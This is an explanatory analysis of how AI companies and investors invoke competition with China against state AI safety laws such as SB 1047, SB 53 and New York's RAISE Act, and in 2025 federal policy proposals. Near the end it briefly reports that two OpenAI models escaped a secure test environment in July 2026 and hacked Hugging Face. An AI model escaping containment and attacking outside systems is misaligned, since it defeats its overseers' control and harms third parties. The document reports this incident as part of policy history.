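# How AI Developers Use Competition with China to Argue Against Regulation

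## What is the argument from competition with China?

American companies that build advanced AI, along with their investors and trade groups, often argue that lawmakers should reject or weaken a proposed AI rule because it would help China catch up with or overtake the United States. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made this argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. In OpenAI's submission, its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), listed the laws that individual American states were trying to pass as one of China's advantages. Lehane wanted the federal government to cancel out any benefit China might gain from American companies having to obey "overly burdensome state laws".

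The China argument appeared in disputes over data privacy and antitrust law before it was applied to AI safety, according to a 2023 account in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks. At a hearing on privacy, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress that American companies must be free to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or Chinese competitors would pull ahead.

### Frontier developers, states and Congress

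A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, defines frontier developers as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the threshold for those as $500 million in annual revenue.

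These companies face state laws because Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted some, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that a state may also go first in the hope of forcing Congress to act or gaining leverage in negotiations over a federal rule. In September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, Congress still looked unlikely to act, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

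Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, when Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies, it has mostly done so to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single outlier state, or to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. Congress has usually replaced the state laws with a federal rule. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

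Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad. In AI, they apply mainly to the advanced chips that developers need to train and run models, and the main target of the American controls is China. These controls slow Chinese developers, while safety rules, if the China argument is right, slow American ones, so both affect the gap between the two countries.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, comes up often in this argument. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and run. R1 came close enough to the best American models to make people doubt that China was far behind.

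### The five premises

Advocates seldom lay the argument out in full. With its assumptions written down, it runs as follows.

1. The contest over frontier AI has very high stakes, and China is trying to win it.
2. The American lead, meaning the time in months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, is small.
3. The proposed rule would slow American developers appreciably.
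4. The rule would not bind Chinese developers, and China would not match it with a rule of its own.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should reject the rule or replace it with something lighter.

Lehane asserted most of this in a few pages. Lehane described a contest between democratic AI and the authoritarian AI of a Communist Party determined to lead the world by 2030. The date matches China's 2017 AI development plan, which aimed to make the country a major world centre of AI innovation by that year. Lehane conceded that R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but took it as evidence that the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing". Lehane added that state laws could impose burdensome compliance work and would be harder to enforce against Chinese companies. Lehane did not weigh any of this against the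 harm that the state laws were meant to prevent, which left the last premise undefended.

If American developers lead Chinese developers by *L* months, a rule delays the Americans by *d* months, and it (or a Chinese equivalent) delays the Chinese by *c* months, the remaining lead is *L* − *d* + *c*. The China argument assumes that *c* is zero, and that *d* is large enough and *L* small enough for the difference to matter. A two-week delay would leave five and a half months of a six-month lead, but it would halve a one-month lead.

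A rule that slows work continuously, rather than once, would shrink the American lead over time. If it slowed American progress by 5 percent, and both countries otherwise moved at the same speed, a six-month lead would last ten years. At 25 percent, it would last two years. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the claim that a rule would slow the US down is incomplete without an estimate of how much and for how long.

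Someone can accept the first four premises and still support the rule, because they establish only that the rule has a drawback. The argument also needs the fifth premise, which compares probabilities. A single rule is unlikely to decide which country leads in AI. At most, it makes losing the lead somewhat more likely, while making some accident or misuse somewhat less likely. The case against the rule therefore depends on how these two changes in probability compare when each is multiplied by the harm at stake. Comparing the full harm of a lost race with the modest benefits of one statute overstates that case, and advocates of regulation can make the same mistake in reverse by crediting one statute with preventing a disaster outright.

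In 2023, Navigating AI Risks analyzed the problem using two variables: how desirable regulation is, given its effect on innovation, and whether the United States is on course to keep its lead. It concluded that the lead and the risks were both large enough to justify guardrails, even if they slowed innovation somewhat. It was published before DeepSeek released R1 and described China's best alternative to ChatGPT as subpar. Its view of the lead therefore needs newer evidence, though its point about weighing the risks does not depend on when it was written.

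### Versions of the argument

The same appeal to China supports several different complaints, and some of them need far less than the full set of premises.

The simplest complaint is that complying with regulation takes engineers, money and time, so American models come out later and China gains ground. In an interview quoted by Navigating AI Risks, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that regulating before anything bad has happened will "slow everybody down" while China is busy starting new things. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump gave a similar reason for restraining the states, saying that letting them clutter the field with rules was too risky in the race with China. This version of the argument needs every premise, including that the American lead is small, because a country that is years ahead could lose a few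 weeks and still be ahead.

A related complaint is that the laws bind only domestic firms. Lehane called the result "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that China benefits because its companies face different rules from American ones. On this argument, the unequal burden matters more than the size of the American lead, because a lasting disadvantage would erode even a comfortable lead. The inequality comes more from enforcement than from the text of the laws. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by computing power, whatever the company's nationality, so a Chinese developer with a large enough model could also fall under it. But a California official would struggle to enforce a reporting duty against a company in Hangzhou, and would find it even harder to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

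The industry uses the word "patchwork" for many differing state laws that apply to the same product. Lehane counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states in early 2025. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, gave a slightly earlier count of 741 and thought the industry's worry reasonable because many of the bills overlapped. However, these totals include every kind of AI bill. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, and that most were narrow. For instance, 22 states acted against AI-generated sexual imagery and 17 acted on political advertising. Only Colorado placed significant requirements on the development of AI. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that conflicting rules had not caused the chaos that was feared.

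The complaint about a patchwork of state laws barely depends on China. Food manufacturers lobbied Congress for uniform nutrition labels in the late 1980s, and carmakers asked for national emissions standards in the 1960s after New York and Pennsylvania threatened to follow California in setting their own. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, neither demand for uniformity was based on a foreign rival. Competition with China makes the complaint more urgent, but the natural remedy is a single federal rule, which could be as strict as any state's. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would set such a rule by requiring transparency and independent assessments nationwide. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, one of the bill's supporters presents it as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork.

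The copyright version of the argument concerns training data instead of safety. AI developers train models on huge collections of text and images, many of them copyrighted, and American courts have yet to settle how far this is covered by fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Lehane argued that Chinese developers will ignore copyright regardless and probably already have the same data, so a strict American rule would handicap American companies while doing little for authors. Without fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument is stronger than a complaint about cost alone because it claims that the rule would also fail to protect authors. But it assumes that an American company's payment for a book is worth almost nothing to the author if a Chinese company uses the book without paying, which authors suing American companies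 would dispute.

Finally, developers argue that regulating frontier AI should be left to the federal government because it is a matter of national security. OpenAI (2024) made this argument in its letter opposing California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and said it supported federal regulation that would keep the United States in the lead. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the letter said that only a clear federal framework would preserve the American advantage over rivals such as China. Fu and Phillips-Robins partly support this argument. They regard model development as the strongest case for federal rules because it is a national industry in which the federal government is building unusual expertise. But while Congress passes nothing, telling a state to leave the subject to Washington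 has the same practical effect as opposing the state's rule.

The table sets out which premises each version needs.

| Version | High stakes, China trying to win | Small lead | Rule slows American developers | China not bound | Losing the lead is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laws that bind only domestic firms | Yes | Helps, but not essential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
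| Patchwork | Only for urgency | No | Yes, through differences between laws | No | No, if a federal rule gives equal protection |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes, through lost training data | Yes | Yes, against the loss to authors |
| Federal jurisdiction | Yes, as a security matter | No | No | No | No, if a federal rule gives equal protection |

### Three kinds of rule

How much a rule slows anyone depends on what it requires. Public debate tends to conflate three targets of regulation that differ greatly in this respect.

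Disclosure rules make developers publish how they handle serious risks and report what goes wrong. California's SB 53 is the leading example. California Assembly staff noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for a company's safety plans, and Latham & Watkins point out that it doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, though Illinois also requires an independent audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events through June 2026, found that the modest state bills that became law mirror what the industry already does. If that is right, the China argument is weakest against disclosure rules, because they should add little delay for companies that already write safety plans.

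Licensing and liability rules demand more of companies than disclosure rules do. A licensing rule makes a company wait for permission before it trains or releases a model, and a liability rule makes it legally responsible for harm or for failing to take reasonable care. CSIS notes that OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was closer to these rules than to disclosure rules because it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Later state bills dropped that requirement. The delay from licensing and liability rules could be negligible or serious, depending on how quickly a regulator decides and how cautious the threat of lawsuits makes a company.

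A halt stops the development of more powerful systems for a fixed period or until developers meet some condition. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, for example, asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A halt is meant to slow development. If American developers stopped alone for six months and Chinese developers continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by about six months. The dispute is over whether China would stop too and, if it did not, whether the danger from more powerful systems justifies losing that much of the lead.

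An argument can therefore be strong against a halt by one country but weak against a requirement to publish a safety plan. Lehane did not distinguish between the two lighter kinds of rule. The 781 bills covered every sort of AI legislation, while Lehane's one example of state regulation on frontier model security was SB 1047, which had been vetoed almost six months earlier.

Companies that make different versions of the argument would have reason to respond differently to a Senate draft from September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A company whose real objection is to the patchwork of state laws, or to states meddling in national security, has little reason to oppose such a bill. A company that fears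 falling behind China if it is slowed down has more reason to oppose this bill than to oppose SB 53.

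## How was it used against state AI safety bills?

Opponents first used the China argument in a major state fight in 2024, over California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill that February. Investors, AI companies and trade groups wrote letters against it all summer, but some discussed China much more than others.

### What SB 1047 required

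The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. No model was that large when California Assembly staff analyzed the bill in June 2024. They estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth as much computing power.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol listing the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

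The state attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. A court could also order a company to shut down or delete a model, but only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Senator Scott Wiener softened the bill in August. According to Fortune (2024), the amendments replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped a proposed state regulator. The final Senate vote was 29–9, his office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

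Supporters denied that any of this would slow developers much. The Assembly staff called the requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the companies said they already followed. Wiener similarly pointed out to investors that AI companies had already promised the White House they would take safety measures. But breaking a law is far riskier for a company than breaking a promise, and much of the opposition was about that added legal risk.

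### Andreessen Horowitz's website and letter

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, pressed the China argument hardest. It launched a campaign site, stopsb1047.com, claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The site also gave Californians a form letter to send their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. By July, Fortune (2024) listed losing the lead to China among critics' standard objections. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already found the subject effective with politicians. He said his AI policy conversations in Washington changed once China came up, according to Mollman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*.

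The firm's formal letter to Wiener is quite different from the website. The letter, dated August 2, 2024, contains seven objections to the bill, concerning startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and the treatment of open-source models (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). None of the objections is about China, which the letter mentions in only two passages.

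In the first passage, the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models" and that this made it the worst time to impose new burdens. His argument relies on the premise that the American lead is small, which he supported with a single *New York Times* article.

In the second passage, Ramaswamy warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries, including China. The evidence for this was weak, and none of the companies cited had moved to China. Most had moved their headquarters or built large facilities in places such as Texas and North Carolina. The others, Apple and Meta, had held back AI products from the European Union. A developer that leaves for Texas takes jobs and tax revenue from California, but it doesn't shrink the American lead. Ramaswamy also argued that the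 bill would not apply to developers outside California. If so, a company could avoid it by moving to another state.

Most of the letter was about cost and legal risk. Ramaswamy argued that startups would need expensive outside lawyers and that company officers would have to swear to uncertain predictions under penalty of perjury, a criminal penalty that the August amendments later removed. Ramaswamy also wrote that at least three existing models had passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a threshold in the bill. But that threshold applied only to further training of a model already above the main threshold, and no such model existed. Ramaswamy's prediction that the bill would cover more models over time was better supported. At the growth rate the letter cited, 4.1 times a year, the largest models would have grown tenfold and reached the main threshold in about 20 months.

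Unlike many opponents, Ramaswamy addressed what the bill would achieve. The letter called the benefits to California "essentially nil" because existing laws punish people who build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws mostly apply after someone has tried to do harm, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to test for the danger beforehand.

### The risk to open models

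Some opponents argued more specifically that the bill might help China through its effect on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The letters usually called these models open source. Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, argued that companies would stop releasing such models if the law held them responsible for whatever other people did with the models. Startups that build on free models might then turn to Chinese ones.

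Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method Stoica had helped devise. California never enacted the bill, but Chinese open models overtook American ones anyway. DeepSeek released R1 less than four months after the veto. SB 1047 might still have hurt American open models if it had become law.

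The fear of liability had some basis in the bill's text. A developer would have remained responsible for a model that others retrained with less than about a third of the original computing power. The Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. The shutdown duty was less of a threat. Ramaswamy claimed that it covered models outside the developer's control, but the June text did not require developers to shut down derivatives they didn't control. It counted even unmodified copies as derivatives, so a copy on a stranger's computer would have been exempt.

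### OpenAI's letter and the replies to it

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon named China in only one sentence, about a federal framework, and did not claim that the bill would help China. Elsewhere in the letter, he raised concerns about America's technological lead several times without naming a rival, and he put as much emphasis on the risk that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

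Kwon mainly argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should handle the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that SB 1047 dealt with, because federal agencies have the expertise. Kwon also argued that states would spread the few experts too thinly by competing for them. Kwon was content to leave narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

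Kwon cited members of Congress in support, above all Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, she had warned of a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California". She argued that much of the progress in AI had come from open-source work, which the bill might discourage.

The federal framework that Kwon preferred was fragile, consisting largely of voluntary commitments, an executive order by President Biden and bills that Congress had not passed. The Republican platform adopted in July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025.

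Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported. This was largely fair, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves. Wiener overreached in adding that OpenAI had accepted the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", because Kwon had only supported the intent behind some of them. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but pointed out that it had not.

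To answer the point about national security, Wiener cited two former defense officials who backed the bill: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Weber welcomed the bill's cybersecurity requirements because he was concerned that an adversary might steal a powerful model. This concern makes competition with China a reason to support the bill. If Chinese hackers could copy the best American model, the months-long American lead would matter much less, so a rule that makes theft harder could protect that lead even if it slows developers somewhat.

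Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also responded to the company in an open letter that August. They pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. They also saw no prospect that Congress would act in time. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India access to an early OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. He told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

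### Letters that left China out

Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), whose members fund many of the startups in question, did not mention China in its letter of August 6. It warned that the bill would "undermine America’s global leadership in AI" and encourage developers to move to "other states or nations", but it gave far more space to California's jobs, office rents and tax receipts. Part of the letter was out of date, since it attacked a test for "hazardous capability" that the Assembly's privacy committee had moved to replace in June.

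*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent on August 22, also does not mention China. The Chamber called the bill premature, said it duplicated federal work, and feared that small businesses would lose access to open-source models. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked for a veto, arguing that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". They also objected to the shutdown mandate and to a requirement that data centers check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model.

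The passages that The Markup quoted from Meta's and Google's letters don't mention China. The parts of the letters quoted in the press focus on California and open models. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The Markup's quotations from a letter organized by the startup incubator Y Combinator don't mention China either. The more than 130 signatories of that letter feared that vague language could "kill California tech".

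China may not have been these groups' main objection to the bill. Or they may have chosen arguments to suit their readers, since state legislators answer for California's jobs and budget and have little to do with foreign policy. Andreessen Horowitz's approach fits the second explanation, because the firm raised China in its slogan for the public and liability in its letter to the bill's author.

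Wiener answered the warnings that companies would leave California by pointing to the privacy law the state passed in 2018. He told startup founders that technology companies had said everyone would leave if the law passed, and that after it did, "That did not happen."

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The veto message by Newsom (2024) does not mention China. His main complaint was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this complaint is a reason to regulate more models. Newsom also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not a company used it in a high-risk setting.

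Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing "I disagree" to those who thought that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence.

Newsom was concerned about competition, but mostly as it affected California. He opened his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against holding back innovation. Earlier in 2024, he had said publicly that overregulation could put the state in a "perilous position". The reasons he gave for the veto do not depend on the China argument, though it may have influenced him privately, since a governor need not list every reason for a veto.

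A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also falls mainly on the largest developers. This suggests that the size threshold was not decisive either. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of those companies.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's second letter

Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom convened experts to study frontier AI, and the law reflects their June 2025 report, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. They must generally report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

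While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI made China more central to its argument. On August 11, 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) repeated to Newsom the complaint from the March submission to the White House that Chinese companies would escape state laws and benefit from the "inconsistent standards" burdening their American competitors. Kwon had said only that a federal framework would help the United States against China. Lehane also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had encumbered California's aerospace industry.

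In the letter, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed either the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which Lehane said already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. He did not mention SB 53 by name or ask Newsom to veto it.

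This concession weakens the argument about competition with China. If OpenAI could accept the European requirements and still compete with Chinese developers, similar requirements in California should not have added much to its burden. Lehane could still object to doing similar work twice in different formats, and OpenAI (2025) warned in its public summary of the letter that such "patchwork regulations" would bog down American companies. Neither the letter nor the summary includes an estimate of how long the delay would be.

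Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet, a technology trade group, and others opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to California Assembly staff. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety plans. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

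### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored a similar bill in New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined them up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

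Opponents of the RAISE Act used the China argument with little qualification. In November 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the heads of Leading the Future, a political group preparing to spend heavily against Bores's campaign for Congress, called it an example of the patchwork of state laws that would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quoted their statement. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the group's backers, had used a similar slogan on its 2024 website. The group's heads also complained of lost jobs and weaker national security, among other things, without explaining which part of the bill would cause any of these harms.

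Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The table compares the two laws with the bill Newsom vetoed.

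| | SB 1047 (June 2024 text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Written, with a copy to the state | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
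| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Required outside audits | From 2028 | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The dropped provisions were the ones most likely to delay a release or expose a company to large penalties. That fits the industry's complaints about cost and liability at least as well as its warnings about China. Outside audits returned in 2026, when Illinois became the first state to require them, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In it, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, asked the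 leading companies to agree to slow development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outside bodies verifying compliance.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI's position had changed by then. In July 2026, two of its models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards.

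OpenAI acknowledged that this would be costly, saying that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request is hard to reconcile with Lehane's letter of August 2025, because a California law with stricter requirements than New York's would make state standards less consistent, and Chinese developers would be no more likely to obey it than before. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, according to a report by Nair in the trade publication Forkast. One of them, SB 813, provided for independent assessments of AI risks.

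## What did the companies ask of the White House in 2025?

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025. On February 6, four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what federal AI policies the plan should include. Comments closed on March 15. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that helped run the consultation, later posted 10,068 responses online.

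Officials asked for ideas that would sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Vice President JD Vance had meanwhile told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. A company that opposed a rule could therefore explain how dropping it would help America compete, without addressing whether the rule's benefits outweighed its burdens.

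The timing also helped, because DeepSeek had released R1 on January 20, less than three weeks before the request appeared. On the day of the request, Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, called R1 a "Sputnik moment" in an interview, Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). The United States had responded to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, mainly by spending public money on science and creating a space agency. Perault concluded that companies should not have to comply with different AI laws in different states.

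R1 was good evidence that the American lead was small, but it did little to show that regulation was the reason, because DeepSeek had caught up with an industry that was already lightly regulated. When R1 came out, no state had a frontier safety law in force, and President Biden's executive order had sought to place only what Platformer called "light guardrails" on companies.

Companies also cited R1 in support of very different policies. OpenAI cited it in favor of fair use, Meta in favor of open-weight models, Andreessen Horowitz in favor of federal control over AI development, and Anthropic in favor of government testing of models. Since companies could cite R1 for any of these policies, it served mostly as an argument for acting quickly.

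### OpenAI's list of Chinese advantages

OpenAI's 15-page submission, signed by Lehane, listed four strategic advantages that China has. Two of them come from the Chinese state's own powers. Lehane wrote that China, as an authoritarian state, can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money, and that it can use the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building infrastructure abroad, to coerce other countries into adopting Chinese AI.

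The other two advantages, which Lehane called "regulatory arbitrage" and "copyright arbitrage", come from laws in democratic countries. Regulatory arbitrage ordinarily means moving business to wherever the rules are lightest, but Chinese developers would not have to do anything to gain from an American state law. The term makes a burden on American companies sound like a Chinese strategy. Copyright arbitrage covers the European Union, where owners can opt out of having their work used for training. It also covers the United States, where Lehane counted the lack of a statute clearly protecting AI training as a benefit to China.

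In the submission, Lehane did not estimate how long state AI laws would delay developers. He wrote only that the work of complying "may hinder" competitiveness. He did give figures for other delays. A power transmission line can take ten years or more to complete, federal security approval for a cloud product takes 12 to 18 months, and a company can wait a year or longer for the clearance it needs to do classified work.

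The omission matters because delays can overlap. Google told the White House that a shortage of new energy supply was the "core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. A developer waiting for electricity can write a safety plan in the meantime, so the plan may not delay its next model at all. A rule that held up the release of a finished model would add to the delay.

### Testing in exchange for protection from state laws

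Lehane proposed a voluntary federal arrangement in place of state rules. Participating companies would work with a federal body, perhaps a remodeled US AI Safety Institute, which would test their models and keep the government informed about risks. In return, the government would share classified intelligence about threats, make it easier for the companies to win contracts, and give them "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on frontier model security, such as SB 1047.

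The trade offered the government little that was new. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) noted that most leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this sort of testing under Biden. The difference was that they would now get something in return. Lehane also described no standard that a model would have to meet and no duty to hold back a model that did badly. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases, whereas the trade would have left that decision to the companies.

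The idea has some merit. Federal agencies know things about nuclear and biological weapons that no state agency does. A company that fears lawsuits may be reluctant to let officials document what its model can do, and protection from liability could make it more open. Companies would also have a reason to join, because those that stayed out would remain exposed to state law. But the proposal as drafted would protect any company that took part. A stronger version would make protection depend on the company's test results or on the safeguards it adopted afterwards.

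The trade also addresses only part of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Lehane introduced it as relief from all 781 pending state bills, but the detailed proposal would preempt only rules on frontier model security. Companies would still have had to follow any of the other bills that passed.

In August 2024, Kwon's letter for OpenAI against SB 1047 argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the most serious risks from AI. Seven months later, OpenAI asked for preemption of state rules without any binding federal rules to replace them. Meyer concluded that OpenAI, which had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago", no longer wanted federal legislation. That is slightly off, since Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". OpenAI still needed a federal law, but the law's main effect on frontier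 safety would be to remove state requirements.

This weakens the case for leaving AI safety to Washington. Someone could agree with Kwon that states shouldn't regulate frontier models and still want those models regulated, but Lehane's proposal offered only voluntary testing. Lehane did not explain the change. It may have been a response to the new administration's hostility to rules or to R1, or OpenAI may have changed its mind about how much regulation the risks called for.

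### OpenAI on chips and copyright

Lehane's plan for export controls started from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 to stop China from obtaining American chips through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 were in the top tier and could import American AI chips without a cap, according to Meyer. Most others were in the second tier and faced limits.

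Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but change who belonged in them:

- Tier I would take in American allies and other countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and pose a low risk of passing chips on. They would face no caps.
- Tier II would shrink to countries that had failed to stop controlled chips from reaching China or its partners. They would face stricter security requirements but could work their way up.
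- Tier III, meaning China and a small group of aligned countries, would have no access to American AI systems.

Lehane also suggested extending the controls on Tier III to more kinds of chips and to the components needed to make them, and coordinating bans on Huawei's chips among friendly countries.

In the formula for the remaining lead, these controls on China would increase the Chinese delay, *c*, and relief from state laws would reduce the American delay, *d*. The rest of the plan was about sales. Lehane asked officials to think in terms of the "Total Addressable Market", meaning everyone who might buy a product. A larger Tier I would give OpenAI more countries in which to build and sell, but it would also give smugglers more places to buy chips without a cap. Lehane partly addressed this risk by proposing security rules for data centers in Tier I countries.

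On copyright, Lehane warned that the race would be "effectively over" without fair use, but American companies could still get the data by paying for it. More than 400 people in the film industry, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, made this point in their own submission, asking AI companies to negotiate licenses as other industries do. Platformer called the idea that paying for data would hand China an immediate victory "absurd".

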